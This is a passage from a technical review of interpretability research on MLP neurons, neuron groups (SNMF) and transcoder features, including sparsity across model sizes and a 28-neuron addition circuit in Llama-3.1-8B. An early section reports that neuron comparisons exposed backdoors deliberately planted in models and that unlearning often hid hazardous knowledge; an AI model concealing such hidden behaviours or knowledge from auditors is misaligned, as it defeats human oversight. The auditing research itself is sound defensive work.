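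When used as steering vectors, the neurons did about as well as trained methods. This result isn't directly comparable with the SNMF steering scores, because Shone and Dunlap chose suitable neurons from the whole model (almost 460,000 in Llama-3.1-8B), while Shafran and colleagues scored all 100 features without selection. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what they add to the output, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had found separates SAE features that steer well from those that don't.

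Shone and Dunlap then compared individual neurons before and after finetuning. They used models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which appears only in response to a particular cue. Finetuning reused functions the neurons already had, and looking at the changed neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour.

The same approach raised doubts about unlearning, or training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity questions appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The SNMF erasure experiments of Suslik and colleagues also measured success mainly by lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model no longer uses it when it answers.

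### Larger models need more neurons per token

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the MLP neurons, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

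The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3 it dropped from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token, all layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
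| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the budget, which is 2.9% of a model's loss. Larger models have a lower loss, so they have to stay closer to their original predictions. The budget lets a loss of 3.0 rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 by only 0.058. This could hardly explain a twentyfold increase, but it might matter for Granite's 1.4.

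inneratom-ai also corrected the figure for the model that Goodfire had tested. Counting the shared expert, which the original test left untouched, the share of neurons kept is about 18% instead of 7.8%. Ranking the neurons of the shared and chosen experts together brings it down to 12%, which is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models.

Another of the study's results suggests that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. Expert neurons seemed unusually selective, activating most strongly on just a few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. If a router sent an expert mostly punctuation, for example, even an unselective neuron would have few different tokens to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The study didn't run this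 check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the explanation may not apply there.

These results are consistent with Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, since a token could need 286,000 neurons that all have clear descriptions. But they show a limit to how useful readable neurons are, because explaining a prediction involves far more of them than one would expect from the 92.2% figure.

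### Which texts did the tests use?

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the Goodfire results depend on the texts behind them. Interpretability research is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post lists kinds of text that deserve separate tests, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random words, odd tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

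An average loss isn't enough to answer this objection. Suppose ablation raises a loss of 2.0 by 0.058, and the whole increase comes from 1% of tokens. On those tokens the loss rises by 5.8, which makes the correct token about 330 times less likely. The average would be the same if the loss rose by 0.058 on every token. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would reveal the difference.

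The objection has some support from 2021 work, cited by Shone and Dunlap, in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. However, the descriptions from Tigges and colleagues led to new texts with record activations, so they are more than summaries of one corpus. Even so, a description can correctly predict how to activate a neuron and still omit a rare trigger that matters for safety. This problem is worse for SNMF because its groups came from a few hundred sentences.

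### What would a group add to readable neurons?

The first benefit would be a shorter explanation. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons for a single token is about 4,600 per layer, which is too many descriptions for anyone to read. If an SNMF group contained 1% of a layer's 21,504 neurons, or about 215, then 22 groups could in principle cover the 4,600. But the groups would also have to reproduce the activations accurately enough to preserve the model's predictions, which is much harder than including the right neurons.

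Some tasks need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons and found that about 100 of them control subject-verb agreement. For a behaviour like that, a researcher could examine every neuron in the circuit and might not need to group them.

Groups could also use weak activations, where the evidence for readable neurons is poorest. Suppose a concept raises the activation of each of 100 neurons by only 0.3 standard deviations. One neuron detects the concept with an AUROC of about 0.58, barely better than guessing. If the neurons' other variation is independent and normally distributed, their average gives 0.98. Real neurons share some of their variation, which limits the gain. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the AUROC of the average falls to 0.74. That is still far better than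 one neuron, but with this correlation, adding more neurons soon stops helping.

A third reason to group neurons would apply even if MLP layers had no superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be orthogonal without aligning with individual neurons. Suppose recipes give two neurons the activations $(1, 1)$ and court rulings give them $(1, -1)$. There are as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to both. The sum of the two activations identifies recipes, and the difference identifies court rulings.

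AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, seems to work more like this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with the principal components of their activations and found that the components' explanations were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet's age may be part of the reason, since Cammarata blames messy neurons partly on old architectures. In language models, Shone and Dunlap's 1% is evidence against many such mixtures on the output side.

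The weekday groups are consistent with readable neurons. A core neuron that fires on all seven days detects weekdays in general, and an exclusive neuron detects a particular day. Cammarata's size experiments suggest that a wider network should have more neurons for individual days, and that its weekday groups should depend less on the core. His experiments used images, so this prediction would need a separate test in language models.

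If neurons have reliable descriptions, these can also be used to check SNMF. The neurons with the largest weights in a "recipes" group should have descriptions that relate to recipes. If the descriptions concern unrelated subjects, the group may reflect a coincidence in the 200 training sentences, or the neurons may have meanings that only appear in combination. Testing the group on new text would help distinguish these explanations. The test should also include the group's best single neuron, since Shafran and colleagues' comparisons don't show whether the other 142 neurons in a Llama group improve on the best one.

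## Do learned dictionaries find the same neurons and groups?

Transcoders provide a way to check neuron groups without relying on SNMF. They are trained to imitate an MLP layer without using its neurons. If a transcoder feature still reads from and writes to the same directions as a neuron, or as a few neurons together, then two unrelated methods have found the same unit.

Few researchers expected many such matches. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) described interpretable features as typically combinations of "extremely many neurons". But Arora and colleagues later found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse and faithful as those made of learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) followed up by comparing neurons and learned features directly.

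### Neuron features

A transcoder feature has an encoder direction $e$, which it detects in the layer's input, and a decoder direction $d$, which it adds to the output. A gated neuron has one output vector but two detecting directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski needed a single direction to compare with $e$. When a neuron is strongly active, its activation is close to $g_i u_i$, which rises fastest when the input moves along

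$$\nabla a_i \approx u_i\,w^{\text{gate}}_i + g_i\,w^{\text{in}}_i.$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are about equal in magnitude, this is a multiple of $w^{\text{in}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ for positive activations and of $w^{\text{in}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ for negative ones. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the directions of the same neuron. These thresholds are far above what chance would produce. In Gemma 3 4B, where the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the closest of the layer's 20,480 units.

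Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders. The table shows some of their results. The two single-layer columns use a threshold of 0.6, and the two averages use 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary, layer two-thirds up | Share of activations, same layer | Share of activations, first half of layers | Share of activations, second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
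| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they are active much more often than other features. In most of the transcoders, they account for over half of all activations two-thirds of the way through the model. The pattern is weaker when each half of the model is taken as a whole. With the stricter threshold, neuron features account for most activations in the later half in only seven of the 13 transcoders, and in two they are more common in the earlier half. They are nearly absent from the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B.

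The share of neuron features also depends on the training method. Public transcoders for Gemma 3 use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned activation threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. In these transcoders, neuron features made up only 13% to 25% of activations.

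A neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, and the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. Most neuron features therefore behave like the neuron with its weak activations removed.

### Do different training runs find the same features?

Dictionary training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a dictionary's features are properties of the model rather than of the training run, a second run with a different seed should find them again.

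In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as the same feature if the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a counterpart. Many of the unmatched features still had accurate descriptions, so a feature can be interpretable even if another SAE doesn't learn it.

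Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to pairs of their TopK transcoders.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of reproducible features. The same contrast appeared in SAEs trained on the layer's output, where 83% of neuron features reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the others.

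JumpReLU gave a very different result. Of its 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared across seeds, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 were therefore reproducible without resembling any single neuron. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. These reproducible non-neuron features are the best candidates for neuron groups, but Shabalin and Piotrowski leave them to future work.

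Features that fail to reappear may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, changing only the random seed. Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. But together they occupied nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run.

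A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

These are also at right angles to each other and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis, so all three would count as unstable at a threshold of 0.7. If the axes were neurons, both runs would have found the same group of three neurons and divided it differently. A test for this would have to compare sets of features between runs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only individual features.

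### Comparing local derivatives

A transcoder can produce the same output as a layer but compute it differently. Olah (2025) showed this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a layer that returns the absolute value of each input number. Transcoders normally learned the correct rule, but when the training data repeated one input, with its first three numbers equal to 1 and the rest 0, the transcoder learned a special feature for that input.

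For those three numbers alone, let $p = (1, 1, 1)$. The feature $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ gives the correct output $(1, 1, 1)$ when $x = p$. But if the second input rises to 1.1, the real layer returns $(1, 1.1, 1)$ and the feature returns $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$.

The Jacobian $J$ captures this difference. It is the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in a layer's output for any small change in its input. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured how well a transcoder's Jacobian matches the layer's with the cosine

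$$\cos(J, J') = \frac{\sum_{m,n} J_{mn} J'_{mn}}{\lVert J \rVert_F\, \lVert J' \rVert_F}.$$

In the toy case, the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix and the transcoder's is a matrix of ones, so the cosine is $3/(3\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.58$ even though the outputs at $p$ are identical.

A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of $d_f e_f^\top$ over its active features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could calculate it separately for neuron features and for the other features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features scored 0.05. Across the layers of six Gemma transcoders, the other features scored around 0.1.

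Even a faithful transcoder can't score 1, because the rank of its Jacobian is at most the number of active features. Olah also expects superposition to add small components to the layer's Jacobian that a good transcoder should ignore. Pruned neurons (the MLP with all but its most active neurons set to zero) scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders in late layers. They have a built-in advantage, because their contributions are terms in the Jacobian they are compared against.

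A real neuron group need not fail this test. Take $n$ active neurons whose detecting directions $e_i$ and output vectors $v_i$ all have length 1 and are at right angles, and suppose each contributes $v_i e_i^\top$ to $J$. A feature that merges them has $d = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i v_i$ and $e = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i e_i$. The sum in the numerator is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d \cdot v_i)(e \cdot e_i) = n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = 1,$$

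which is the same as for a single neuron, whatever the size of the group.

Neuron features make up about two-thirds of activations in this layer. If the other features were clean groups of this kind, with contributions at right angles, they should score about $0.3\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.21$. They score 0.05, which suggests that most are not such groups. However, the derivative of a gated neuron shrinks with its activation, so the test would largely miss a group of many weakly active neurons. The test also doesn't measure the effect of large changes to the input.

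### How far does training move a feature?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the features' final directions with their random starting directions. A direction that barely moved during training reflects chance more than it reflects the model. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up nearly at right angles to their starting directions. For other features, the median cosine between the starting and final encoder directions was 0.48, and the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

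Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, had noticed the same tendency in SAEs trained on the residual stream. They trained versions in which every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These versions scored close to normal SAEs on the usual measures, such as automated interpretability (0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs) and targeted editing of facts (0.73, compared with 0.72). Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

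But a feature that stays near its starting direction may still have learned something. At a cosine of 0.48, only 23% of the feature's squared length lies along its starting direction. In the JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most live features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

The leftovers also interfere with the seed test. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same direction $s$, but each keeps a random leftover $r$ that has a cosine of $c$ with the final feature. The features are then

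$$\sqrt{1-c^2}\,s + c\,r_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{1-c^2}\,s + c\,r_2,$$

and since random directions in a large space are almost at right angles, their cosine is about $1 - c^2$. This falls below 0.7 whenever $c$ exceeds 0.55. Over 40% of the non-neuron features in the TopK transcoder are probably past that point, so they would fail the seed test even if both runs had learned the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski present seeds, derivatives and movement as three independent pieces of evidence, but for TopK transcoders the seed and movement results partly measure the same fault in training.

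### Good reconstruction and good prediction

Transcoders reproduce an MLP layer's output more accurately than pruned neurons do. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average output. Pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B had an FVU above 1, so they did worse than guessing the average. The model's predictions also moved far from its original ones.

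Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for each layer, $\hat y = Wy + b$, where $y$ is the output of the pruned MLP. With this correction, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower than with transcoders, although the FVU was still higher. This held across several models.

The two measures can disagree because FVU counts errors in every direction equally. Suppose a layer's output is $(3, 4)$ and only the first number affects the prediction. The approximation $(0, 4)$ has a squared error of 9 but changes the prediction, while $(3, 0)$ has a larger squared error of 16 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

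However, the comparison is uneven. The correction in Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights per layer and was trained directly to reduce the KL divergence. The public transcoders had no equivalent adjustment, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the neurons.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't require recovering the original neurons either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained small gated MLPs to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons as the layer reproduced 72.6% of the originals at a threshold of 0.7. One with an eighth as many reproduced only 0.9%, yet its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was just 0.152. The original layer has a neuron for opening brackets that no neuron in one of the copies closely matches. Several of that copy's neurons for dashes, commas and digits together provided part of the bracket neuron's effect. A group of units in an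 imitation can partly replace a single neuron in the model, so groups found in a substitute need checking against the original.

### Word pairs and small groups of neurons

Learned dictionaries have their clearest advantage over single neurons in detecting specific pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features as detectors for 113 general properties of text, such as its language or sentiment. In all eight models, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature. Transcoders won mostly on tasks about word pairs.

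They therefore tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "public health". The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other, so a detector for a single word would fail. The table gives the AUROC in the first layer for the best single unit and for a classifier that uses eight units. The last column shows how often the target pair appeared in the text that most activated the best single unit from the first six layers.

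| | One unit | Eight units | Top text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.988 | 0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.992 | 0.999 | 21.7% |

Many transcoder features are dedicated detectors for their word pairs, but no neuron is. The transcoder result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained, since an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen reached only 2.6%. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons, single neurons reached 20.1%.

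The column for eight units is the most relevant to neuron groups. In all six layers of both models, eight neurons together detected the pairs at least as well as one transcoder feature, so small groups of neurons do contain the information. But the classifier used labelled examples to choose and weight the neurons. The test also included only texts with one of the two words, so the groups might respond to unrelated text as well.

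Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) dealt with this second problem in an earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They looked for neurons that detect 21 compound terms in the Pythia language models. For "social security", they found three neurons in one early layer that responded to the pair and mostly ignored either word alone. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". But the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

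This is the same arithmetic as in the recipe example, but in a real model. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it suits word pairs especially well because a token can complete only one pair at a time, so the same neurons never have to represent two pairs at once.

They also warn that a group can outperform its members for other reasons. A classifier for athletes might combine separate neurons for footballers, swimmers and other kinds of athlete, with only one active for each person. Or a classifier for living female footballers might combine three neurons with clear meanings, one each for living, female and football. Checking which neurons are active together identifies the first case. SNMF would tend to miss that kind of group because it groups neurons that fire together. It can't rule out the second case, though, because it doesn't distinguish combinations of clear neurons from combinations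 of ambiguous ones.

### Four neurons for "red"

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar group by working backwards from a transcoder feature. They gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt asking it to translate the Russian word for "red" and traced the units that contributed to the answer. In layer 22, one of the model's neurons fires on "red" but also on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and a third on "red", "ted" and "teddy", so none of them represents only "red".

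One of their TopK transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". To express one of these in terms of neurons, they used orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the neuron whose output vector is closest to the feature's decoder, removes the part it explains, picks the neuron closest to the remainder, and so on. Four steps gave

$$d \approx 0.68\,v_{5039} + 0.38\,v_{7405} + 0.15\,v_{10100} + 0.09\,v_{4137}.$$

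Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent", and neuron 7405 responds to colours. "Red" activates both, "transparent" activates only the first, and "blue" activates mainly the second. The other two neurons respond to things spelled like "red", such as "rip" and the letter R.

The combination of four neurons has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The four neurons account for 72% of the feature's squared length, and neuron 5039 alone accounts for 53%. Adding neurons always improves the fit, but if the rest of the feature were random, the three best additional neurons would raise the cosine only to about 0.74. A second "red" feature used mostly the same neurons, and its cosine rose from 0.58 to 0.78.

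Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence. They chose a single prompt, and the features came from an older transcoder than those used in their main experiments. On the same prompt, the public Gemma transcoder had only neuron features, including one with the same ambiguity between "red" and "transparent" as neuron 5039. Their ablations suggest that the neurons contribute to the answer but don't establish that the model treats the four-neuron combination as a unit.

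### Training dictionaries towards neuron groups

If transcoder features are small groups of neurons with some noise added, training could try to make this cleaner. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried three ways in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

- Neuron initialisation starts each encoder at a neuron's detecting direction instead of a random one.
- A neuron feature transcoder assigns 16 features to every neuron and sign, and they can be active only when that neuron is among the most active in the layer.
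- The sparse neuron reconstruction loss (SNRL) rewards each feature for being close to a weighted sum of its four nearest neurons.

With neuron initialisation, the share of encoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to at least one neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Features in TopK transcoders tend to stay near their starting directions, so much of this alignment may come from the initialisation.

To see whether features correspond to groups, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how often, when a feature was active, at least one of its second to fourth nearest neurons was among the layer's 128 most active. They then tested whether the features divide a neuron's activations into meaningful clusters. Earlier work, including *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) and *NeuronScope* (2026), had grouped the texts that activate a neuron into clusters by meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead looked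 for clusters that could be identified using a few other neurons.

For each of 50 random neurons, they took the 4,096 contexts that activated it most and grouped them by which of the neuron's features was strongest. As a baseline, they ran k-means with 16 clusters on the activations of the other neurons in the layer. They then gave a judge model texts that strongly activated the four neurons closest to each of two clusters, and used it to classify a new context into one of the two sets. Random guessing would score 0.5.

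| Method | FVU | Second to fourth neuron active | Clusters matched to four neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoder | 0.195 | 0.77 | 0.731 ± 0.030 |
| Neuron initialisation | 0.209 | 0.70 | 0.629 ± 0.031 |
| Neuron feature transcoder | 0.221 | 0.66 | 0.598 ± 0.033 |
| SNRL | 0.213 | 0.57 | 0.657 ± 0.030 |
| k-means | n/a | n/a | 0.764 ± 0.027 |

All three changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, but none produced better groups. SNRL was meant to favour combinations of four neurons, yet it seems to have moved features towards their single nearest neuron and away from the other three. The ordinary transcoder already had the closest relation to several neurons. It scored 0.77, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance if all neurons were equally active, although some neurons are active much more often than others.

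Plain k-means scored highest, which surprised Shabalin and Piotrowski. Its lead over the ordinary transcoder is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 0.04), so the two may be equally good. Its lead over the three modified transcoders is much clearer. The test also suits k-means, because it groups contexts by the same neuron activations that the judge uses to tell them apart.

Even so, the result is encouraging for SNMF, a softened form of k-means. A natural next step would be to run SNMF on the contexts that activate a single neuron, because it would let a context belong to several clusters.

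### Groups of dozens or hundreds

Learned dictionaries give the best evidence for single neurons and for groups of about three to eight neurons, whereas SNMF groups contain about 92 to 154. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to interpret diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Their methods favour short lists because people can inspect them.

An SNMF group might still depend mainly on a few neurons. If a Llama group gives its 143 neurons equal weights and their output vectors are orthogonal, the best four neurons have a cosine of only $\sqrt{4/143} \approx 0.17$ with the whole group's direction. If a few weights dominate, the cosine could be as high as in the "red" example. Shafran and colleagues could calculate this cosine from their existing features. Public transcoders also exist for Llama-3.1-8B, so one could compare each group's direction $W_V z$ with the decoder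 directions for the same layer.

A failure to match would not settle whether large groups are real. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations and suspect, based on informal work, that weak ones can be just as interpretable. A concept that slightly raises the activations of a hundred neurons might never make any of them one of the layer's most active.

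## Does a neuron group explain how the model computes something?

Whether a group has four neurons or 143, recorded activations show only that its members were active together. They don't show how the layer turned its input into those activations. Let $a$ be the activations on one token, $y$ the coefficients that SNMF assigns to it, and $r$ whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so that $a = Zy + r$. Multiplying by $W_V$ gives the layer's output:

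$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V a = \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i f_i + W_V r.$$

This equation holds for any features and any coefficients, because $r$ contains everything they miss. It is informative only when the last term is small. In that case, the $k$ numbers in $y$ are a good summary of what the layer writes to the residual stream.

But the equation doesn't explain where $y$ comes from. SNMF finds $y$ by fitting $Zy$ to the recorded activations $a = \sigma(W_K h)$. The input $h$ and the detecting weights $W_K$ affect $y$ only through $a$, so the layer must compute $a$ before the fitting can start.

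Two layers can therefore compute different things yet have the same factorisation. Let $x_1 = 1$ if a text is about a court, and $x_2 = 1$ if it is in Korean. In the first layer, every neuron in a group outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is positive only if the text has both properties. In the second, every neuron in the group outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. If all the court texts in the sample are Korean, and all the Korean texts are about courts, the two layers have identical activations on the sample. If they also have the same output vectors, they have the same features, coefficients and directions $f_i$. However, an English court ruling would activate the group only in the second layer.

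In one special case the weights do give the coefficients directly. If no two groups share a neuron, the best coefficient for group $i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \sum_j Z_{ji}\,\sigma(k_j \cdot h)\right)}{\lVert z_i \rVert^2}.$$

For a group in Llama, this is a sum of about 143 nonlinear functions, so it is accurate but not much easier to understand than the layer itself. When groups overlap, as the weekday groups do, each coefficient also depends on the other features.

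An explanation of what a group does in the model needs at least the following parts.

| Part of the explanation | What the SNMF work provides |
|---|---|
| What activates the group | Its top tokens, and an estimate of the direction it reads |
| What the group writes | The direction $f_i = W_V z_i$ |
| How large the error is | Shafran and colleagues give no figure |
| What fails without the group | Suslik and colleagues removed several groups at once, which lowered accuracy on questions about a concept |
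| Which later parts of the model read it | Nobody has traced them |

Only the second row is complete. The top tokens show when a group is active, but several rules could pick out the same tokens. Suslik and colleagues' estimate of the input direction ignores the nonlinear function between detection and activation. The steering results suggest that later layers respond to many of the directions, but they don't show which neurons or attention layers respond.

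### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Researchers have filled in most of the table for one group of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around a circle, even though it arranges the months in one.

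They located the addition with DAS, the supervised method that learns a subspace for a task. They copied part of the residual stream from one prompt to another, and trained the subspace so that only one variable changed. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer worked every time, so the MLP had evidently combined the two inputs. But the circle of months did not appear at that token position until layers 22 to 25.

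Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks and showed that the intermediate result was an ordinary number. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. (This count includes an odd error in which the model answered 114 instead of 14.) The model often computed the right sum even for questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October".

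To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each output vector lies in the subspace for the answer. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The subspace for addition has 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead lowered it to 86%. At the same threshold, all the neurons for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours, were among the 28.

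### How the neurons represent a sum

The 28 neurons form clusters, each with its own period $T$. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a cluster, activations rise and fall as the sum increases and repeat every $T$ steps. The neurons write to a plane in which the sum $n$ is a position on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

Each circle represents the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and four of the circles have these positions:

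| Period | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 22 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Angle | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |

The neurons in a cluster produce these angles together. Their output vectors point in different directions around the circle, and the sum of these vectors, weighted by the neurons' activations, points approximately to the right answer.

The circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers up to 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Feucht and colleagues found one neuron that fires when the sum is odd and another that fires when both inputs are even. Removing just these two neurons shifted probability in the model's answers from the correct month to neighbouring months.

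Gated neurons are well suited to this computation because they multiply two numbers. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs, then

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

In an idealised layer, one neuron could multiply the cosines of the two inputs and another the sines, and the difference would be the cosine of the sum. Real neurons are less tidy, but when the question is about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 read one input through the gate and the other through the linear part. In neuron 8887, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the linear part responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. For plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs.

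This account explains what activates the neurons, what they write and what fails without them. Keeping only the 28 neurons lowers accuracy by nine points, which is a measure of the account's error. Most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues do not explain how later layers turn 14 into February. They studied one model and only questions about moving forwards in time.

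*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had earlier found similar neurons in Llama3-8B without this overall structure, and it describes the model's method as a bag of heuristics. One of these neurons, in the first MLP layer, fires on numbers ending in 8. The paper also finds that about 1% of the neurons in an MLP layer are enough for the arithmetic circuit to work well.

### The same neurons in a transcoder

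Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders recover the addition neurons. In the wider of two public transcoders for layer 18, they found 87 features that passed the same threshold of 0.4. For 63 of these, the output direction closely matched that of one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output and measured accuracy on addition.

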